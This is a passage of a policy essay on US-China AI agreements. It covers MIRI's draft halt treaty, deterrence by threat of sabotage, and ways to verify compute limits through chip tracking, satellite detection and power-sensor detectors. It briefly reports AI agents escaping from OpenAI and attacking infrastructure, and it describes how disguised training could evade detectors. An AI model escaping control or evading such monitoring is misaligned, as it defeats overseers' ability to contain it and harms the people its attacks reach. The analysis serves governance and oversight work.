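If the proposed wait delayed American superintelligence by 126 days and Chinese developers did not slow down at all, an American lead of six to 12 months would shrink to roughly two to eight months. The United States would still be ahead, though uncomfortably close at the lower end. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up the whole lead. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but no American law can require Chinese developers to slow down.

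## Agreements between states

The United States and China can each regulate their own AI developers, but neither is likely to hold them back for long while the other country's carry on. An agreement between them could require as little as a phone call when an AI system gets out of control, or as much as a complete stop to frontier training.

### What each kind of agreement demands

| Agreement | What each side gives up | Why it might accept |
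|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | Some secrecy about its failures | The other side could mistake an accident for an attack |
| Shared testing methods | Some knowledge of what its tests look for | A safer foreign model is less likely to escape or help terrorists |
| Limits on particular uses | Speed and surprise in war | Each fears the other's automated weapons |
| Cap on training | The chance to pull ahead with larger models | It no longer has to match the other's largest training runs |
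| Halt | Everything that more capable AI might bring | It believes that superintelligence would destroy its builder too |

If agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI in July broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers and might blame the US government. A quick warning from Washington would help Chinese engineers block the agents and give officials a reason not to retaliate. The United States would lose little by sending it, since the victim would probably notice the attack anyway. Governments would be more reluctant to report an escape that no outsider had noticed, even though a warning would help most at that stage.

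States also give up fairly little by sharing testing methods, because a safer Chinese model does not make an American one weaker. But some tests are sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen contains information that could help a person design one. Governments could describe how they run such tests without exchanging the questions and answers.

A limit on uses, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, leaves states free to develop AI at full speed. They still accept a military risk, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. In return, each state is less likely to face a war started by another's software error. But a commander could remove the human approval step by changing a setting, and other states wouldn't see the change.

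A cap on training compute is the first of these measures that would restrain the race itself, and its level matters as much as having one. If the largest American model had used 10²⁷ FLOP and the largest Chinese model 10²⁶, a cap at 10²⁷ would stop American models from growing while Chinese models could grow tenfold. Equal limits on annual growth would instead preserve the gap, which would suit the United States better than China.

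A halt would require the greatest sacrifice, because both countries would give up medical and economic benefits as well as military ones. A government that thinks the danger is small, or expects to control whatever it builds, has little reason to sign.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

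The United States and China then discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for such incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

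China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Beijing did not confirm this, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as saying only that it respected the American wording.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the governments to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the arrangement included no commitment to slow AI development.

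Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, VOA reported. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but does not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval covers the operation, an AI system could then choose hundreds of targets by itself. Neither government has explained how the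 understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not describe them or say when negotiations would begin (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

By early December, the known results of the dialogue were mostly arrangements for further talks. Reports from Shenzhen mention no shared test and no list of incidents that each side must report. Ordinary military contacts were more regular. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, and a working group on unsafe encounters met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a memorandum on preventing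 accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thought talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Chinese officials could see the infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

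### What each government thinks of slowing down

Trump has rejected a slowdown more clearly than Xi. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said the United States was ahead. In Shenzhen he told other leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, and when he announced the guardrails he worried that AI "may be too super". He seems willing to accept rules against particular dangers as long as they don't cause the United States to lose its lead.

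China's government has not said whether it would accept a slowdown. Asked about Amodei's essay, its Foreign Ministry called for cooperation on AI and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the essay, Amodei had called for cooperation with China and for tighter limits on its access to chips. The state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In the same month, he accused unnamed countries of using national security as an excuse to keep technology from others, as The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reported.

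Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what China's cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting China's computing power. The US government has not answered that question. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing could see a proposal for a joint slowdown as a request that China stay behind.

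### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda by Barnett and Scher (2025), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

In *Light-Touch*, private companies continue to develop AI with little government control. Barnett and Scher know of no credible account of how this could last, because they expect governments to step in once AI becomes strategically important. They also expect developers to release highly capable models openly, which could help terrorists make biological weapons.

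In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. It would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, and align its systems. It would then have to turn its lead into a decisive advantage without letting a few officials seize power.

In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

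MIRI prefers *Off Switch and Halt*, in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them to stop it worldwide.

Barnett and Scher rate the danger of each scenario as follows. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
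|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and the first column depends heavily on MIRI's view that nobody knows how to align superintelligence. Someone more hopeful about alignment would lower the first rating for a national project, but would still have to deal with the dangers of war and lock-in.

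Building the off switch first has a political advantage, because governments that disagree about whether to stop can still agree that they should be able to. The same powers would help them deal with terrorism and other threats. But each government would have to let others learn where its chips are, because computing power can't be shut down if it can't be found. A country that is ahead may also suspect that its rivals will want to use the switch as soon as it exists.

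### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty from late 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, so China would have an equal seat from the beginning, unlike in Forethought's plan for a joint project. The council would start small so that it could change the rules quickly, but other powerful states could join later.

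The treaty would set two limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

These limits are very low. The upper one is a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, and a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would bar members from training a model that large. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues set the limits cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting them too high could be disastrous.

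Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A small business or university group could therefore keep its own hardware, but could not quickly train a forbidden model on it.

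The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval, could produce what now takes 10²⁴. The council could keep lowering the limits, but ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Sudden advances are even harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power by itself as two average years of progress.

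The research ban would cover work on more capable general AI and any work that would make compliance with the treaty harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so intelligence agencies could watch for violations, and inspectors could interview the researchers.

The coalition would also need nearly every other country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would offer new members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would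 start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then try to disrupt the project in other ways.

### Objections to the draft

Tracking chips and watching researchers would give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of a superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control of them among several countries, and making their use transparent. A dictatorship might still use the treaty to justify watching its scientists more closely, and other members might tolerate this to keep that country in the coalition.

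The draft may already be somewhat out of date. It concentrates on training because controls on using AI would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty would need such controls once AI could substantially automate its own development. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point may be getting closer. If governments signed the draft now, researchers could still secretly use existing models to look for better algorithms. The treaty would therefore probably need limits on using the strongest existing models for AI research, which would be harder for inspectors to enforce than a ban on very large training runs.

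Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China were not worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to the full treaty. They therefore propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A channel for communicating about incidents could be one of the first. But Biden and Xi's understanding on nuclear weapons led to little for a year and a half, so an early agreement does not guarantee further progress.

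### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. It is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

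If one state came close to building AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They could start by spying on it and secretly tampering with its equipment. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expects this response gains little from racing to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are hard to defend. They recommend that governments explain the steps of escalation to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities.

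The idea requires very little trust. It also works when governments disagree about alignment, because a government that fears American domination has as much reason to stop an American project as one that fears extinction.

Deterrence depends on a threshold that every country can see being crossed, and AI development has no obvious one. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from its shock waves, but a company can begin recursive self-improvement inside its data centres without any outward sign. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement, probably with worse evidence and less time.

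Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to cross the line, and that spies would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where it is and 10% of cases where it isn't. The probability of a real alarm is then 4.5% and that of a false one is 9.5%, so only about a third of alarms would be correct. If a government thinks losing the race would be five times as bad as the conflict that an attack might cause, it should attack whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20%. It would therefore act on every alarm, and about two-thirds of its attacks would hit projects that weren't about to cross the line. If the false alarm rate fell to 1%, more than four-fifths of alarms would be correct.

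Governments can currently see large projects fairly well because frontier training takes many thousands of chips. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. They also find that deterrence through the threat of sabotage requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the project and sabotage it. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 improving their security, which helps against theft and escapes but makes this kind of deterrence less reliable.

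Sabotage does not always lead to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, and Iran replaced them without going to war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States might respond very differently to a Chinese attack on an American data centre, especially if the attack also cut power to a city or killed staff. If the attacker hid its involvement, the victim might retaliate against the wrong country, but claiming responsibility would put the victim's leaders under pressure to respond.

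A developer could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, each adding perhaps a few weeks of progress. Threats therefore seem better at discouraging a sudden dash than at slowing steady progress, which MIRI also fears.

A treaty can include the threat of sabotage. MIRI's coalition would disrupt a rogue project if sanctions failed, but it would have an agreed limit, inspectors to report violations, and a council to decide on a response. Without a treaty, each government would decide alone what counts as a violation, and the accused would have no trusted way to disprove the accusation.

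### Lessons from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it during the Vietnam War, when they agreed on little else. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

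In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason, since bombs are expensive and American allies had some protection without them. Still, it shows that two hostile superpowers who would both lose from the spread of a weapon can agree on rules and persuade almost every other country to accept them. MIRI's proposed coalition relies on the same kind of influence.

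The NPT, however, let its leading members keep their weapons. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. A similar treaty on AI would leave two racers, the United States and China, which could continue towards superintelligence while they prevented everyone else from trying. Under MIRI's draft, those two would stop as well. In this respect it resembles the Baruch Plan, which failed, more than the NPT.

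A halt would also have to be more reliable than the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty survived these failures because another nuclear power makes the world more dangerous but doesn't end it. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single failure of a halt could cause human extinction. In that case, a treaty that only slowed the spread of dangerous AI would gain time but could not provide lasting safety.

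### Whether a treaty is feasible

Sceptics can point to plenty of evidence in recent politics. According to The Insider, *The Washington Post* judged in September that Beijing's scepticism and Trump's rejection of a slowdown made a strict agreement unlikely. The US and Chinese governments could not finish even a modest tariff deal before they met in Shenzhen. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expected relations to become more confrontational once the new Congress convenes in January. On the sceptics' view, negotiating a halt would use up time and political support that smaller measures need.

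Scher and colleagues think that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because anyone who builds a superintelligence threatens everybody. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders act, since governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Bessent made a narrower version of this argument after Shenzhen, insisting that keeping humans in charge of major military operations was not a matter of competition because both countries wanted to do so.

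The two views are easier to reconcile than they sound, because sceptics are right about governments with their present beliefs, while MIRI is describing what governments with different beliefs could do. As in the earlier payoff table, joint restraint requires both sides to think the danger is high as well as to trust each other. A leader who calls the danger a hoax gains nothing from a halt, however well designed.

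Those beliefs may be starting to change. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, but in November, after technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director, he announced some with Xi. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and VOA reported that one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. This is evidence that frightening events can make politicians more open to rules, but it comes from one country over a few weeks, and Trump has not said that he would slow anything down.

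China would also have to expect a fair bargain. The Match Act, which Amodei wants Congress to pass, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that this was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Congress could therefore favour slower AI development in the US while passing a law that makes it harder to negotiate an agreement with China.

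Supporters of export controls can reply that the controls give the United States something to trade. Scher and colleagues propose rewarding members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A first agreement could let China buy more chips if it used them only in monitored data centres and kept to a training limit. The United States would have to observe the same limit and admit inspectors to its own data centres, which may be harder to get through Congress than the chip sales.

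## How compliance can be checked

Congress would have little reason to admit Chinese inspectors unless American inspectors could find out whether China was observing the same limit. In the earlier payoff table, when the chance of catastrophe is 50%, each side prefers to hold back if it is certain the other will too. But if it thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back, holding back has an average payoff of 0.35 and racing has 0.4. Holding back becomes the better choice only when a side is more than two-thirds sure that the other is holding back. A limit that nobody can check therefore does little to reduce racing, even if both governments would like to keep to it.

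Better checks can make new agreements possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping the United States and the Soviet Union conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. But checks can't give a government a reason to want an agreement. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, examines a hypothetical US-China agreement to declare all training runs above a set size. Both countries might want this if neither expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance, but a government that did expect it would prefer to keep its runs secret.

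### Why inspectors would look at chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, bases its whole scheme on accounting for the use of AI chips. These chips are physical, expensive and built for this kind of work, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them for months, along with the power and buildings to keep them running. Other inputs are harder to track, since data and algorithms fit on a hard drive and electricity has many other uses.

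Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work took place as described and followed the rules. They would also have to rule out undeclared work on both known and undisclosed chips. Someone who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports from known sites but only 30% of hidden sites, a cheat would build a hidden site, and stricter inspection of known sites would not help catch it.

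### Counting and registering chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of those chips, and three companies supply the special memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this concentration already makes it technically possible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused to take part, the parties to an agreement could stop its production. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

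Chip-tracking records would show how many chips each company buys, which its competitors would like to know, but would reveal nothing about its models. China would have to open its own chip factories to the same tracking.

Tracking new chips doesn't find those already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

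Under an agreement, owners would have to register their chips and the chips' locations. Inspectors could then visit randomly chosen sites and compare the chips there with the register. Baker and colleagues consider this information much less sensitive than a description of what the chips are doing, because nobody can copy a model just by knowing where the chips are. An enemy could use the register as a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite the same danger.

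A register needs little new technology, but it relies on owners to declare their buildings honestly. Inspectors therefore also need ways to find undeclared buildings.

### What shows from outside

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and must remove as much heat. This takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual from above beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

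The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a whole installation with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as installations get smaller. Researchers estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine one by one. They estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts, among millions of ordinary businesses that used about as much power.

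Governments can use satellites today because they don't need permission from the country being observed and the images reveal few secrets. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state that tried hard to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. Their 10-megawatt detection threshold is also based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

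### How long a hidden cluster would need

Whether a missed cluster matters depends on how quickly it could break the limit. The time it needs is

training limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used).

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that training achieves 50% of a chip's top speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the H100. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

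| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 11.6 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

All three limits appear in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. At 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, someone could exceed the limit in less than four months with a hundred chips in a container, which satellites would not detect. At 10²⁷, exceeding the limit in the same time would take 100,000 chips and roughly 100 megawatts. A lower, more cautious limit is therefore much harder to enforce against hidden clusters, even with the draft's ban on keeping more than 16 H100s unmonitored.

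Newer chips are faster and shorten all these times. The million chips that might remain unaccounted for could perform 10²⁷ operations in 11.6 days if each were as fast as an H100 and somebody gathered them in one place. But that site would use about a gigawatt of electricity and be very hard to hide.

### Inspecting a site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods partly by how much access they need. Satellites can monitor a country without its consent, but inspectors need consent to enter a data centre. A country could refuse a visit, so Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a country that refuses is hiding a violation, as in nuclear inspections.

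The simplest task for inspectors is to make sure that chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose joint monitoring of data centres' fences and the gates through which chips enter and leave. They consider this highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to set up. The START nuclear treaty provided for this kind of monitoring. Data centres have security cameras, but foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own and point them at the chips, so that nobody could add, remove or alter chips unseen.

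Such visits would show a rival the building's layout and equipment. The risk is greater if the building also houses military systems, and Harack and colleagues advise governments to start housing those systems separately now.

Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating. If inspectors have no other way to find out, they could order the operator to switch the chips off and then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, but it would also stop hospitals and businesses from using the AI that runs on those chips. Better ways to check what chips are calculating would let permitted uses continue, which would make an agreement easier to accept.

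### Confirming what the chips are doing

A developer could prove what it had done by handing over its models, data and code, but this would reveal its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. Developers would send their encrypted data there, programs that both sides had agreed on would test it, and the other side would receive only the results.

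The inspectors would still need to know that the developer had sent the real data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed to solve this problem. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a *hash* of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data is altered but does not reveal the data. The inspectors would keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The operator would then have to produce the original data for each one in the neutral data centre and show that the declared work leads to the same result.

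Inspectors wouldn't have to check everything. If 0.1% of the records were false, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

Passive glass splitters in the cables would let each country watch what the other's equipment sent, so neither would have to trust the other's electronics. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus relatively cheap parts. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but would not directly reveal secret work that stayed inside. Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because the same AI model can give slightly different outputs each time it runs.

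Sensors attached to AI chips could monitor what the chips are being used for. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He built a detector using only recordings of permitted activity, in which the chip was either running a trained model or idle, and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of forbidden training, some of which Kimpson had disguised using five different methods. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

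At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore most of them, because a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. The test also used a tiny model and did not include an operator who kept changing tactics to evade the detector. The greatest weakness was in the recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making them, the detector could learn to accept training as normal and later miss it.

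Kimpson also describes two earlier tests, from 2026, of detectors that learned from labelled examples to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training from a chip's current with 97% accuracy, even for kinds of model it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% using readings from the sensors built into nine types of chip. Both detectors did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises. The lowest detection rate, 43%, was in Rahman and Tajdari's test. Gargiulo and Kulp brought their rate back to at least 98% by adding a second check.

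The strongest evidence could come from the chips. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. China would also have to believe that a chip designed in America contained no hidden functions, and nobody can examine an entire advanced chip without destroying it.

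New features of this kind would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install separate devices much sooner, perhaps in several months of focused work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. The company is building a pilot system that records the network traffic of a rack of H200s and repeats their calculations. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo gives no results for either project.

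No complete system for checking rules on data-centre work existed when Harack and colleagues published their report in July 2025. They judged that five years of serious effort would be enough to create one, and thought it might take only a few. Five years from publication is mid-2030, more than two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. An agreement signed before such a system exists would have to depend mainly on counting chips, visiting buildings and switching off whatever inspectors could not explain.

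### Witnesses and intelligence agencies

Checking compliance would also depend on people. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner than any technical system, because neither needs new technology. Intelligence agencies are already operating. Staff might report any kind of violation, including one that leaves no trace in a chip's power supply.

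Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87% with 200 people involved, but only 18% with 20. A government could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, so a whistleblower programme would need to give witnesses a safe way to report and somewhere to go. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists such protections alongside technical measures and warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks.

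Intelligence agencies can look for sites missing from a register without the other country's permission. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its source, and other governments may suspect it of inventing the accusation. Inspectors can help by checking the claim independently. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. International inspectors visited the plant the following February, so other governments no longer had to rely on the exiles' claim.

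Harack and colleagues think evidence from people is too unreliable for an agreement to depend on it alone, but it can still help inspectors decide where to look. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence by first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and only later demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing penalties.

### What chip checks can miss

Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. This scope protects universities and small companies from intrusive surveillance, but it leaves out other activities that could weaken a limit.

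Developers may learn to train one model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume they will, in which case inspectors would have to watch small sites as well as large ones. A limit on the original training run also doesn't cover later improvements. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, a tenth of its limit for new ones. But developers can make a finished model more useful without more training, for example by giving it better tools.

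Research on algorithms is even harder to check, because many useful experiments need few chips and the results may fit on a page. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on watching and interviewing researchers, as MIRI's draft proposes. That would intrude much more on people's lives than counting chips, and would probably catch less.

### Checking a halt, a cap and a pacing rule

| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Hardest part |
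|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody is training a model above a low limit | Finding small hidden clusters |
| Cap on training compute | How much computing power went into each model | Connecting work done at different times and places |
| Waiting period before a new model's use in AI research | Which model researchers are using, and for what | Telling capability research from safety research |
| Ban on completing a better model during the wait | Whether the developer is training one | Telling training from permitted use |

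At a known site, a halt is the easiest of these rules to check. Any large training run would break it, so inspectors would need only to confirm that the chips were idle or running existing models. Kimpson's sensor is designed to distinguish these uses from training. Checking is harder outside the known sites, because a halt is usually meant to prevent dangerous systems for a long time and so has to set a low limit.

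A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP makes hidden sites less of a concern, because a violation requires such a large cluster, but it makes known sites harder to inspect. Some large training runs are legal, so inspectors have to know how long each run lasted and whether its result became the starting point for another. A developer could report a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP as two separate runs of half that size, and the chips' power use wouldn't show that both belonged to the same model. Inspectors could find out by examining the saved weights in the neutral data centre.

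Some proposals avoid part of this problem by also limiting how fast a cluster can calculate. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that combines a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP with a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. A cluster working at that speed would take more than three years to reach the cap. Inspectors could enforce the speed limit largely by counting the connected chips.

Amodei's waiting period, which would delay a new model's use in capability research, would be much harder to check with hardware. A technical system might eventually prove that a particular computer was running an older, approved model, which Amodo lists among the claims its tools could support. But if safety research is exempt, as it is under Anthropic's own rule, the new model would be allowed to run in the same offices, and sensors can't detect whether a researcher's question is for safety or capability research. Evaluators inside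 the company could judge this better, though they could also miss a lot.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a kind of pacing that raises the same problem. Once automated AI research became dangerous enough, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Somebody would have to decide which research was riskiest and which was safer. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification so that pacing is an option.

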